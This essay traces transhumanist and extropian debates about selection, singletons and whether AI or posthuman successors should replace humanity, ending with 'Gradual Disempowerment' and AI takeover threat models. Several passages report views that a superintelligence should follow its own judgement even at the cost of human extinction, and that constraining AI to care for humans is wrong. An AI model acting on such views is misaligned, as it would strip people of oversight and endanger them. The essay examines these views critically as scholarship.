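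The comparison is still useful, because rules affect selection whoever or whatever enforces them. Thieves leave fewer copies of themselves if theft is impossible, and careless copiers leave fewer if every new citizen needs a living space. Bostrom remarks that societies shape the reproductive success of all creatures living in them. Max More wanted thieves to compensate their victims and parents to bear the full social cost of their children, and both rules would change which types multiply. He already favoured steering in this sense, though he didn't call it that.

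Bostrom and More therefore disagree less than the terms "spontaneous order" and "singleton" suggest. More could accept Bostrom's 1998 upload world, in which people can't rob or injure each other and are free to form whatever communities they like, if he were persuaded that nobody had to be in charge of it. Bostrom's list of possible singletons also includes a widely shared moral code that maintains itself, which is close to what More hoped a market society would have.

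Bostrom and More would still disagree about what to do if the rules worked and the music lovers disappeared anyway. More judged a result by whether people had freely agreed to the steps that led to it, so he would have had no grounds for changing the rules. Bostrom would raise the tax if nobody who was left enjoyed anything.

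## Whose values should judge what replaces us?

Bostrom would count the music lovers' disappearance as a loss even if everyone left were content, but he would be judging by the values of people who no longer exist. In his warning, he always judges a future by present human values, however rich, clever and stable that future is. Various people have answered that whatever wins deserves to win, that wiser minds will judge better than we can, that our values are parochial, or that descendants always differ from their ancestors.

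### Does whatever wins deserve to win?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University and a hero to many extropians, came close to saying so. In 1993 the writer Mark Dery asked him what his robots would mean for society. Goertzel reports that Moravec called the question largely irrelevant, because people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket". Moravec said that there had always been unhappy lives and horrible deaths, and that in the long run only what is left over matters. He asked whether the extinction of the dinosaurs matters to us now. Dery objected to comparing failed reptiles with people at the bottom of society, and Moravec said he would make that comparison.

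Goertzel allows that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, but he found this detachment hard to reconcile with Max More's hope that superior beings would be benevolent. *Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?*, a recollection by someone who spent nine months in Moravec's laboratory in 1986, describes a staff researcher who took the idea seriously. The researcher expected intelligent spacefaring robots to replace humans in about fifty years, thought this was a good thing, and was working hard to bring it about. The visitor considered the idea central to Moravec's book *Mind Children*.

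Bostrom's example of a plague that kills every mammal is enough to show that survival doesn't prove merit. Moravec could reply that robots differ from germs because they would think, explore and carry on what humans had started. That is a better argument, but it depends on what the robots are like, and their victory does nothing to support it. If the robots' lives are worth living, they would be just as worth living in a world shared with humans.

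The question about dinosaurs doesn't help Moravec either. We aren't troubled by their extinction, but even unconscious machines would be untroubled by ours. Almost any winner could pass this test, so we can't use it to tell a good one from a bad one.

In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) writes that superintelligent AI might well cause human extinction, but might also preserve much of what is worth preserving in humanity and so be our "worthy descendants". Bostrom could agree, because he doesn't care whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. But to call a descendant worthy, we need a standard other than survival.

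### Would wiser minds know better?

Yudkowsky (1998) thought humans were the wrong ones to choose the standard. On 2 December he told Paul Hughes, another member of the extropians' list, that he didn't trust the goals people are born with. He said evolution had produced them for its own purposes among hunter-gatherers, and anyone who put survival first was "embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". He thought fun was just as arbitrary. He believed goals, like beliefs, could be correct or mistaken, and he wanted the correct ones.

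He expected only a superintelligence to find them. Two days later Yudkowsky wrote that he would defer to its opinion even if he knew the result would be our death, though he had never proposed to exterminate anyone himself. Assuming that anything is good at all, he put the probability that the Singularity was good at 98 percent, and that human awareness was good at 40 percent.

Hal Finney asked how anyone could pick out the one true morality from an infinite number of possible rules for ranking actions. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether there was one, but he hoped a superintelligence could find out. Hughes imagined the arrival of the Borg, the *Star Trek* species that forcibly absorbs others into a collective mind. The Borg were plainly more advanced than we are, but Hughes would rather resist them and become more intelligent on his own terms.

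Bostrom disputed the premise that nobody knows what is right. He argued that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If we already know some simple moral truths, one of them may be that people now alive should have a chance to become posthuman. Then it would be right to delay the Singularity by a year if that greatly improved their chances. He granted that our values might be an arbitrary effect of evolution, but replied that the laws of physics might be arbitrary too and are still real.

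Yudkowsky would say only that such torture was "not right" with a probability of at least 90 percent, though he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He feared that human morality was wrong, as the belief in a flat Earth had been. He reasoned that if it was right for humans to survive, superintelligences would be bound by the same reasoning. If they were not bound by morality, there would be a real problem, but he saw no way to find out "short of trying it".

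The comparison with the flat Earth is weaker than it looks. People could check the Earth's shape by watching ships and shadows, but Yudkowsky described no observation that would reveal a moral mistake. Also, if his trial went badly, nobody would survive to learn from it.

Bostrom worried mainly about motivation. He thought a superintelligence could tell good from bad but might not care, just as some very intelligent people are wicked. He argued that its builders should therefore give it strong moral drives and a morality that places great value on human survival. On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He warned that a careless definition of "human" might condemn someone to live for ever, forbidden to upload or even to relieve their own boredom. He put the chance that constraining an AI would lead to paradise at 1 percent, and he wrote that making sure superintelligences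 were kind to us would be immoral. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck, far too big for anyone to divert.

The next day Bostrom (1998) proposed trying to steer posthuman evolution as early as possible, before it picked up speed. He argued that a superintelligence could work out how people intended their moral terms to apply, so nobody had to define every word in advance. The builders could also let humans or their descendants overrule the other rules by democratic vote. He admitted that a mistake might still destroy humanity. But he thought people should protect their own survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, simply because they want to survive.

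He added that sparing humanity would be a wise insurance policy even from Yudkowsky's point of view, in case human life had great moral value. Yudkowsky's own figure, that humanity uses about one part in twenty trillion of the Sun's power, strengthens this argument. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that human life is good, that otherwise it is worthless rather than bad, and that superintelligences would create value in proportion to the power they used. Leaving us our share would then be worthwhile if a good human world were worth more than one eight-trillionth of everything else they could do with the Sun. But this calculation counts only the power given up, and Yudkowsky objected that a badly designed safeguard could create a hell. Bostrom thought that risk was slim and that the democratic clause would reduce it further.

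### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky later rejected his own position. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he reconstructs his 1997 reasoning. He had reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome has zero value, so no choice is better than any other and we can ignore the possibility. If life does have meaning, humans have failed to find it, so we should build a superintelligence that can.

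He now saw that the number zero was irrelevant, because it would also make no difference what anyone chose if every outcome had a value of 100. More importantly, he had assumed without noticing that "right" means whatever an argument could compel any mind to do. People don't use the word that way, since they can think it wrong to kill a child without believing that every possible mind would agree.

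*That Tiny Note of Discord*, the next essay in the series, traces the change to a small doubt Yudkowsky had in 2000. It occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute, would probably prefer not to die. Yudkowsky therefore tried to work out what morality programmers could give an AI as a fallback, which forced him to think about morality in detail for the first time. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the change to roughly 2000 to 2003. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he dismissed the hope that any AI must reach the one great moral principle by itself. His proposal for extrapolated volition still relied on wiser judgement, but it started from people's own wishes.

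By January 2009, he had almost reversed his view. In *Value is Fragile*, he argued that the future must be steered, because one without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals" would contain almost nothing of worth.

His later reasons are better than his earlier ones, though changing his mind doesn't by itself prove anything. We defer to a doctor because she knows more than we do and wants us to be well. Nobody would defer to a torturer who knew just as much about the body. So it makes sense to trust a wiser mind only if it cares about roughly the right things, and we have to judge that using some of our own values.

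### Are our values parochial?

In the autumn of 2004, Bostrom told the SL4 list that he had finished *The Future of Human Evolution*. One reader, Sebastian Hagen, wasn't put off by the paper's scenario of minds that work and have no fun. He said that becoming such a mind might be one of the first things he did after uploading, and warned that this probably biased him against Bostrom's remedies. He didn't see why love, art, friendship or sport should matter to the value of human life. He also asked what right we had to declare a society morally insignificant when we might not be able to understand it.

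Hagen cared only about "whatever has objective moral relevance", and he wanted more intelligence to find out what that was. If nothing had such relevance, his actions wouldn't matter, so he disregarded that possibility. Yudkowsky had made essentially the same argument in 1997 but had since given it up.

Michael Wilson, who counted himself among the people trying to build such an AI, replied on 1 October. He asked what, besides the activities on Bostrom's list, distinguishes a human life from a theorem-proving program on a PC. Hagen had complained that steering could make minds much less efficient at solving problems. Wilson answered that lower efficiency only meant that things took longer, and that there was no hurry once society had dealt with competition. He also asked what Hagen cared about enough to devote his mind to. Hagen had said only that he wanted to find out what was worth wanting.

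Wilson pointed out that an all-work mind could be one that had stopped wanting leisure, which would be a change of goals, or one without subjective experience, which would be a change in how it reasoned. He thought nobody should consider such changes without understanding the issues. Hagen's cheerful attitude alarmed him because minds without subjective experience, left to compete, would ultimately fill the universe with selfish replicators. He took this as a reason for a singleton or, if people used extrapolated volition instead, for requiring that everyone affected understand and approve before such minds could claim resources.

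Wilson knew that libertarians would find this hard to accept, because Hagen was proposing to alter only himself. He wrote that he and several others, whom he didn't name, had already had their libertarian ideals "gutted by the realities of posthuman existence", and that any remaining long-term libertarians arguably didn't understand the issues yet. These "realities" were forecasts, since no posthumans existed. His remark shows how much the argument about selection had changed his views, but it adds no evidence that the argument is right.

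Hagen's question about our right to judge deserves a fuller answer than Wilson gave. Bostrom objected to the world of rented modules because nobody in it could benefit from its wealth, not because it was strange. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky hopes for a galactic civilisation of beings whose pleasures he couldn't share. But he expects minds that lack human values to be dull. For example, a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay its single best experience forever.

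A speaker in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a dialogue on the Alignment Forum, objects that humans would look just as dull to a machine that cared only about making squiggles, because we would fill one galaxy after another with happy people and never spare one for squiggles. Every standard belongs to somebody, including the one by which people condemn parochialism. Hagen's reluctance to dismiss a society he didn't understand was itself a human value, and the squiggle-maker wouldn't share it. If we gave up human values to be fair to alien minds, we would lose our reason for being fair to them.

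None of this shows that our present values are right in every detail. People disagree about them, and some people would create a terrible future if they had the power to act on their values.

### Don't descendants always differ from us?

Robin Hanson thinks the case against machine successors is far too broad, because it also applies to our human descendants. He argued this in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), his reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out the same day in September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that nobody can predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful, and that it will probably want something it would kill us to get. They also expected it to feel no joy.

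Hanson asked readers to separate a small "us" from a much bigger "them" among all the future creatures that selection or training will change. We can't predict what "they" will want, and they will be much stronger than we are. By the book's reasoning, they will kill us, so we should prevent them from existing. Few people would accept this conclusion about other people's great-grandchildren. Some people he had talked to said AI was different because it might change faster. He replied that human culture also changes values fairly quickly, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time rather than the number of events that creatures live through.

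One reader answered in the comments that fun-loving minds will exist if fun-loving minds choose to make them. Random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin the engine, but an engineer who understands it can change a great deal and keep it running. On this view, it doesn't matter how much our descendants differ from us, as long as someone who cares about good lives chooses the changes.

This is a good reply on behalf of Bostrom, who asks only that posthumans be conscious and enjoy a range of things for their own sake. But it doesn't fully answer Hanson's point. Parents influence their children's values without anything like an engineer's understanding. Nobody planned most of the changes in human values over the last thousand years, so if unplanned change is dangerous, ordinary human history is too.

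Hanson has come to believe that it is. He calls the problem cultural drift, and an interview with him, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, is headed "humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it". Suppose, for example, that a hundred villages each adopt a new custom, and half of the customs do harm. The harmed villages shrink or copy their neighbours, so customs improve on the whole. If the whole world adopts one new custom and it does harm, there are no neighbours to copy. Hanson titled a September 2026 post on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift". In October he wrote that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless we find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

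In the 1990s Hanson expected strong selection to shape the values of distant colonists, and now he worries that selection on present-day culture is too weak. The two views are compatible, since a rich and connected world may escape selection for a while and face it again later. But Hanson now fears that our culture will decay without selection, whereas Bostrom fears that selection will remove what we value.

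Hanson doesn't want to simply wait for selection to return, because it has worked through mass death. The title of his October post on rising and falling civilisations, "Directed Culture Trials", suggests that he wants people to test cultures deliberately. That would bring him closer to steering than he was in 1998, although he would still judge cultures by how well they adapt.

This test has the same weakness as Moravec's. A culture has to last to do anyone any good, so adaptation matters as a means. But the world of all work and no fun would be extremely well adapted. Hanson himself seems to care about more than adaptation. In an essay quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he writes that his culture's songs, festivals and monuments bring tears to his eyes, and that he feels betrayed now that he sees it as broken.

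### What could evidence settle?

Hanson's quarrel with Yudkowsky and Soares is largely about facts. They think a machine could feel joy, but only if its makers carefully gave it the ability. Hanson suspects that joy and happiness are common among minds of many kinds. Neither side denies that joy matters, so a reliable test for it would settle much of the argument.

The SL4 discussion was also partly about facts. Jeff Medina, another member, doubted that minds would gain anything by removing conscious experience, since blind people are no fitter than sighted ones. Wilson thought an ideally rational mind without human subjectivity would always be more efficient. Medina's comparison doesn't settle the question, because blindness deprives a person of information, while an unconscious mind might use the same information without experiencing it. But Wilson was more confident than the evidence allowed,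 since nobody knows what consciousness does for a mind. Although he considered subjectivity a flaw in reasoning, he called the conscious self that came with it uniquely valuable. So he and Medina disagreed about how much efficiency a mind loses by being conscious, and Wilson would have kept consciousness even if the loss were large.

Whether the all-work mind would suffer is a question of fact too. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, warns against projecting our own feelings onto it. Most of us would be miserable if we had to work constantly and never saw our loved ones, but we can't infer from that how an upload would feel. Suppose Hagen turned himself into such a mind and a perfect brain scan showed that he was delighted. His old friends might still think his life poorer without friendship, and no scan could settle whether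 they were right.

People can also agree that a mind feels nothing but disagree about whether that mind has moral standing. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, reports that many philosophers think only conscious beings have moral standing, but that a growing number are not convinced. They disagree partly about whether a life could go better or worse for a being without experiences. Mogensen also notes that we seem to owe people some things for reasons other than their welfare. If we could owe such things to an unconscious mind, it might have moral standing even if nothing could be good or bad for it.

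Someone who held this view could accept every factual claim in Bostrom's first scenario and still deny that the world of modules was uninhabited. Bostrom's only argument that such minds would lack value is that "most of us" would value them if, and only if, we thought they could have conscious experience. This describes what people value now, but Hagen had asked him to justify those values.

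## What did the dispute change in transhumanism, and who took it up later?

While extropians were arguing about selection on their mailing list, organised transhumanism was moving away from libertarianism, mostly because of ordinary politics and a wish for respectability. The argument contributed little to the move. The clearest trace of Bostrom's warning in an official document dates from 2009.

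### The World Transhumanist Association

In *Announcement*, Bostrom (1998) told the list on 2 February that a World Transhumanist Association (WTA) was starting up, with the aim of "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". It would publish a journal, hold conferences and tell the public about the risks of new technologies as well as the benefits. Membership would be free. His co-founder, David Pearce, was a British utilitarian who wanted to abolish suffering in humans and animals, first with drugs and later perhaps with genetic engineering.

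In his later history, Bostrom explains that the WTA's founders wanted an organisation for transhumanists of all political views, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier groups. Jackson, in *Constructing Futures*, a Christian critique of the movement, also traces the WTA to political differences with the extropians. James Hughes, a sociologist who became the WTA's secretary, gives a similar account in a history of transhumanist politics published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He writes that European transhumanists cared less for anarcho-capitalism than the Americans did, and that some women had left the extropians' mailing list because of its aggressive style of argument.

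The two groups' members differed politically. In early 2002, 56 percent of those who answered a poll on the extropians' list called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Hughes (2006) reported in *Politics of the WTA* that only 10 percent of the WTA members polled in 2005 chose "libertarian", while anarcho-capitalists and followers of Ayn Rand made up 2 percent each.

None of these explanations mentions selection, and the dates make it an unlikely motive. Hanson announced his paper on space colonization a month after the WTA, and in November Bostrom was still looking for a good definition of a singleton.

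Both sides also contributed to the association's declaration. In late March, Bostrom (1998) sent the list a draft, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, whose last article called transhumanism "politically neutral" but added that most transhumanists believed in individual freedom. A later version dropped the remark about freedom, committed transhumanists to the well-being of all sentient beings and supported no party. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 2009) lists 22 original authors, including More, Bell under his pen name, Leitl, and den Otter, who later argued with Yudkowsky about the Sysop.

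The 1998 declaration warned that intelligent life might go extinct through "some disaster or war involving advanced technologies". That wording covers engineered plagues and runaway machines, but not a peaceful market in which minds give up consciousness to save money.

More immediate troubles shaped the WTA's politics. In 2000 Hughes revealed that a neo-Nazi website had joined a ring of linked transhumanist sites. Its author wanted a state to breed a superior species by coercion. The ring's owner shut down the ring rather than expel him, and in February 2002 the WTA voted that doctrines of racial supremacy were incompatible with transhumanism. The neo-Nazi's programme was a plan for steering posthuman evolution, so it gave libertarians a strong reason to distrust such plans.

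In March 2009 the board of the WTA, by then renamed Humanity+, adopted a version of the declaration that comes much closer to Bostrom's warning. It says that realistic scenarios, some drastic and others subtle, could lead to "the loss of most, or even all, of what we hold valuable". It adds: "Although all progress is change, not all change is progress." An extropian of 1991 would have found that sentence hard to reconcile with boundless expansion. The subtle scenarios sound like Bostrom's "whimpers", and he helped write the original, but several people revised the text over the years. It also doesn't name competition as a possible cause of the loss, which could instead come from bad laws or a drug that people find too appealing.

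Fight Aging! criticized the change of tone in *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway*, saying that the newer declaration had far more to do with policy, government and control than with progress.

The WTA's other founding document, its FAQ, dealt mostly with familiar political questions. It conceded that the first people to buy greater intelligence might use it to get richer still. A society that found this unacceptable could raise taxes and provide genetic enhancements through social insurance. The FAQ also favoured extending the rule of law internationally. Rubin (2008), in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?*, quotes Bostrom's remark that global security is "the most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" of the transhumanist project, and comments that this could delay the project for a very long time.

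Rubin, a critic of the movement, noticed that transhumanists often argue as if they were in an arms race: if "we" hold back from a technology, "they" will develop it and gain an advantage. He answered that restraint becomes more practical as more people agree to it and can enforce the agreement. Even the inventor Ray Kurzweil, an ally of the transhumanists, had objected when scientists published the genome of the 1918 flu virus. Bostrom's case for a singleton has the same structure as Rubin's argument. But Rubin was thinking of weapons and dangerous knowledge, whose damage is much easier to see than a slow decline of leisure.

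### Who gets enhanced, and who pays?

The movement's left-wing critics worried mainly about poor people. In September 2000 Goertzel attacked the extropians' politics in *The Extropian Creed*, partly through a portrait of his friend Sasha Chislenko, who had died that year. Chislenko had emigrated from the Soviet Union and regarded government as almost entirely evil. He once told Goertzel, only half joking, that air should be metered and that people who couldn't pay for it should suffocate. Yet he gave his ideas away online and was always willing to help young researchers for free. Goertzel thought the extropian philosophy left out this generosity, which he saw as the best part of Chislenko's character.

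Some years earlier, Goertzel had suggested to the list that compassion might be an ethical universal. By compassion he meant feeling another mind's feelings and acting for its good without asking for anything in return, and he thought complex societies couldn't have evolved without it. A few members flamed him, others answered in the style of Ayn Rand, and then the list returned to its earlier discussion. The list charged a subscription after the first 30 days, and Goertzel decided not to pay.

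He imagined a distant future in which cyborg despots sold air at fifty dollars per cubic metre and quoted extropian writings to excuse it. He saw little risk of this because the extropians were unlikely to gain power. He wanted a "humanist transhumanism", and he hoped and expected that compassion would outlive the human body.

Bostrom's argument gives reason to doubt that expectation. In Goertzel's nightmare, the rich refuse to help the victims, whereas a relative decline of the kind Bostrom described can happen without victims. Compassion may well have helped societies to evolve, but if it stopped helping, something else would have to sustain it. Goertzel didn't say what, so on this point he was about as optimistic as the people he was criticising.

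In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) turned the humane objection into a political programme. He wanted governments to test enhancements for safety, pay for them through national health insurance and protect posthumans from a frightened majority. Because he expected machines to take over much of people's work, he also proposed a shorter working week and a guaranteed income. He argued that the public would ban these technologies unless it trusted somebody to regulate them.

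Hughes also argued that only a state can impose adequate precautions against catastrophe, because a company working on self-copying nanomachines can't insure itself against accidentally destroying the biosphere. He wrote that such scenarios had led More, among others, to move away from libertarianism. They may have influenced More's politics by then, but More gave a different reason when he took markets out of the Extropian Principles in 1998.

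Hughes then criticized Hayek. Libertarians praised the market for having evolved without a designer, he wrote, but transhumanists want to replace the natural with the planned and should put their faith in reason rather than nature. He added that markets need courts and legislatures, and that democracy is as much the unplanned result of millions of people's choices as the market is. This is a fair reply to More's comparisons with genetic evolution, but it does much less to weaken Hayek's main argument, about scattered knowledge, which doesn't depend on how prices originated.

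Hughes's programme didn't address selection, and equal access wouldn't prevent it. If a health service gave all hundred uploads in the earlier example the same free enhancements, the workers would still spend everything on copies and multiply faster than the music lovers. A guaranteed income would only pay for more copies until the money ran out. The programme suits a population that grows slowly, which was a reasonable thing to plan for in 2002.

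Hughes expanded the case in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway* found it remarkably interesting but wrongheaded, and predicted that libertarians would win the future. A conservative review in The New Atlantis complained that libertarian and progressive transhumanists alike reduced every problem to safety or distribution. The reviewer thought it foolish to assume "that things will work out for the best if everybody gets what he wants". Bostrom would agree that this assumption is foolish, though the reviewer was worried about moral decline and Bostrom about what competition rewards. In a later interview, Roux and Hughes discuss how Hughes's allies came to prefer the label "technoprogressive" to "democratic transhumanist".

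### The Proactionary Principle

More, meanwhile, had begun to oppose the precautionary principle, some form of which appears in many environmental treaties. The principle allows regulators to restrict an activity that threatens harm even before anyone has established cause and effect. The Extropy Institute organised a "Vital Progress Summit" in February 2004 to respond to it. According to the institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release*, the summit would also produce a reply to *Beyond Therapy*, a sceptical report on human enhancement from President Bush's bioethics council.

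The dispute resulted in More's *The Proactionary Principle*. He argued that the precautionary principle leads people to assume the worst about new technology and ignore the harm that bans do. Applied consistently in the past, he argued, it would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. He put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions and asked them to count the benefits that a restriction would destroy. He still allowed proportionate restrictions when a harm was both probable and severe.

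In *The Proactionary Principle*, More (2005) presented a revised version in November of that year, with ten parts instead of seven. One part ranks immediate threats above distant ones and proven threats above hypothetical ones. He then lists a preference for the measure with the highest expected value, with extra weight for irreversible harms.

These rules can conflict. Suppose a government can prevent only one of two disasters. The first is certain to kill 1,000 people next year. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people a century from now, so its expected toll is 8,000. Expected value favours preventing the second, but immediacy and proof favour preventing the first. If More meant his criteria to apply in the order he gave them, as his wording suggests, the government should prevent the first. Bostrom's warning that competition could eliminate consciousness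 would get low priority under this rule, because the threat is distant and hypothetical, and by the time anybody could prove it was happening, it might be too late to stop.

More also wanted regulators to discount a harm if people could adapt to it. That makes sense for a chemical spill or a change in the job market. But under selection, the adaptation may itself be the harm, since a population can adapt to fierce competition by losing its interest in music. His last rule, that decision-makers revisit each decision after conditions have changed, has a similar weakness, because the people revisiting it might be the workers' descendants, who would see nothing wrong.

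The most important part of More's rule is the burden of proof, which it places on anyone who wants restraint. Bostrom recommended agnosticism about where unguided evolution would lead. Under More's rule, that uncertainty counts against restraint, because its supporters must show that it is necessary. But More wrote the rule with environmentalists and the president's bioethicists in mind, not Bostrom, and his examples are pesticides, genetically modified crops and medical biotechnology.

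### The Institute closes

In *ANNOUNCE*, Vita-More (2006), who was president of the Extropy Institute and married to More, told the list on 3 May that the institute was closing. Her letter, Extropy Institute's *Next Steps* (2006), described its mission as "essentially completed". The board had voted unanimously to close, and it planned to turn the website into a library and promote the Proactionary Principle.

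Some outsiders agreed, although organisations often say such things when they run out of money or members. Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* said the Institute's time had really ended a few years earlier, when it became clear that the Institute wouldn't expand as the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, had. By about 2005 the WTA had some 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. The Institute's relations with the WTA had been tense at first, but it became an affiliate, and by 2006 More and Vita-More were honorary vice-chairs of the WTA. Nobody involved linked the Institute's closing to the argument about competition.

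The Proactionary Principle outlived the Institute, and the sociologist Steve Fuller later used it against Bostrom's idea of existential risk. In a 2015 essay for IEET, Fuller complained that the idea was "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treated risk as a threat and never as an opportunity. He preferred the approach of Herman Kahn, the American strategist who planned for life after a nuclear war. Fuller thought a disaster that killed many people was much more likely than one that killed everyone, and that people who imagined such a disaster in advance could redesign society to benefit from it. He credited the Cold War with helping to produce the internet in this way.

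This advice is sensible for disasters that leave survivors, but an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense is permanent, so nobody can learn from it and do better. Fuller also asked where the cyborgs were in Bostrom's story of a superintelligence that wipes out humanity. *The Future of Human Evolution* includes plenty of hybrid minds, but their merging and trading of parts may be how consciousness disappears.

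Fuller's best point supports Bostrom's argument more than it weakens it, because it describes well what happens to the music lovers. Fuller thinks the greatest danger is that people come to want whatever world they expect to get. A technology then counts as a success if the next generation has changed its values enough to approve of it, although those who died along the way or kept their old values might disagree.

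### Competition and singletons after the Institute

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for at the time. Yudkowsky thought that a program that could improve its own design might go from unimpressive to unstoppable before any rival caught up. Hanson expected useful improvements to come in small pieces from many places, and AI developers to trade and copy them as other industries do. He warned that people who believe one side will take everything tend to treat everyone else as an enemy. Yudkowsky replied, in a post called "Singletons Rule OK", that a single dominant power needn't ruin everyone else.

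Hanson had argued much the same case against Dan Clemmensen in 1996 and 1998, when he doubted that one grand mind could escape competition. By 2008 the debate had narrowed to the more practical question of how far ahead a single project could get. The answer determines whether Bostrom's warning applies. There would be many competing minds and selection among them if Hanson was right, but if Yudkowsky was right, a singleton might form without anyone's consent, and the outcome would then depend on its goals.

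The psychiatrist Scott Alexander brought the warning to a much wider audience in July 2014 with "Meditations on Moloch", an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch is a god who devours children. Alexander used the name for any competition that makes people sacrifice what they value to keep up.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. In clean water each would earn 1,000 dollars a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm one dollar a month, so with no filters they all earn nothing. If everyone runs a filter, which costs 300 dollars a month, everyone earns 700. But a farmer who switches his off saves 300 dollars and loses one, so he earns 999 while the others earn 699. The others have the same reason to switch theirs off, and eventually they all earn nothing again.

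Alexander acknowledged Bostrom's influence and quoted his *Superintelligence* at length, including its comparison of a dazzling economy with nobody in it to a Disneyland without children. He also argued against the philosopher Nick Land, who was willing to let competition continue because it would produce greater intelligence. Alexander proposed a "gardener" over the whole universe, a superintelligence that cared about human values. This is a singleton in Bostrom's sense and close to what Yudkowsky proposed in 2004.

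Alexander's essay was new in its range, finding the same pattern in early farming, arms races and politics, with no uploads involved. But it also conflates two problems that need different remedies. The thousand fish farmers all hate the result and would sign an enforceable agreement to use filters. The workers who replace the music lovers would have no reason to sign an agreement, because they don't hate the result.

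### Accelerationists and their critics

In 2022 two pseudonymous Twitter users, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, launched "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. They wanted to speed up AI and other technologies and let capitalist competition decide the outcome, and they argued that physics favours civilisations that capture and use more energy. They went further than More, who called extropy a metaphor, by offering thermodynamics as a reason to act.

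They also answered Bostrom's first scenario, arguing that "zombie" intelligences were no cause for worry because conscious minds would have an evolutionary advantage over unconscious ones. This holds only if consciousness does something useful that nothing else can do, which is the point in dispute. But they recognized that their hopes depended on it, and said so more plainly than most extropians had.

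At least one veteran of the extropian mailing list sees effective accelerationism (e/acc) as a successor to extropianism, though neither his view nor the resemblance between the two shows where e/acc's founders got their ideas. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* describes e/acc as being about everything that he and others "used to discuss in the extropian mailing lists", though for the moment mostly about AI. He welcomes its libertarianism but says he is more moderate in practice. A speaker in *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* passes on an acquaintance's remark that the quarrel between accelerationists and AI safety advocates looks like "transhumanist infighting". This speaker endorses the Proactionary Principle but belongs to neither camp, and wouldn't upload without first testing artificial neurons in a reversible way, which adds a trial period to More's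 old advice to customers.

*Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, also describes the dispute in More's terms, with the safety side favoring precaution and the other side favoring learning by doing. But it attributes e/acc's sudden popularity to a reaction among technologists against public distrust of their whole industry. If that is right, many people joined e/acc for reasons that had little to do with posthumans.

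Max More has followed effective accelerationism without simply joining it. In November 2024 he told readers of his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, about an essay he had written on the movement. In June 2025 he began a series on the Singularity with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", followed in August by "The Non-Singular Singularity". Judging by the titles, he seems to expect great change but no sudden break with the past. His 2004 principle also allowed for proportionate restrictions. In it he urged readers to let a thousand flowers bloom, but to inspect them and "weed as necessary".

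The latest version of Bostrom's worry appears in "Gradual Disempowerment", published in January 2025 by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. A government funded by income tax, for example, has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and in work. It would lose that reason if it could raise nearly all its revenue from data centres. Companies and governments that relied more on AI would outcompete those that kept humans in charge, and people might lose their influence over all these institutions at once. This could happen without uploads and without any AI trying to seize power.

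The mechanism in "Gradual Disempowerment" resembles Bostrom's world of rented modules, where each step saves money and nobody chooses the outcome. Hendrycks argues that selection makes the AIs themselves selfish, whereas "Gradual Disempowerment" describes institutions changing, within a human lifetime. A person could own shares and grow richer throughout, like the leisured type in the growth example, and still have less and less say in how the world is run.

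Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this would happen if developers could easily make each AI do what its designers intended. People could then ask their own AIs to warn them of what was coming and act for them. His reply is good when people lose out through ignorance or bad advice, but weaker when everybody understands the problem and competes anyway. For example, a perfectly loyal AI would tell each fish farmer to switch off his filter unless it could get the other 999 to sign and keep an agreement.
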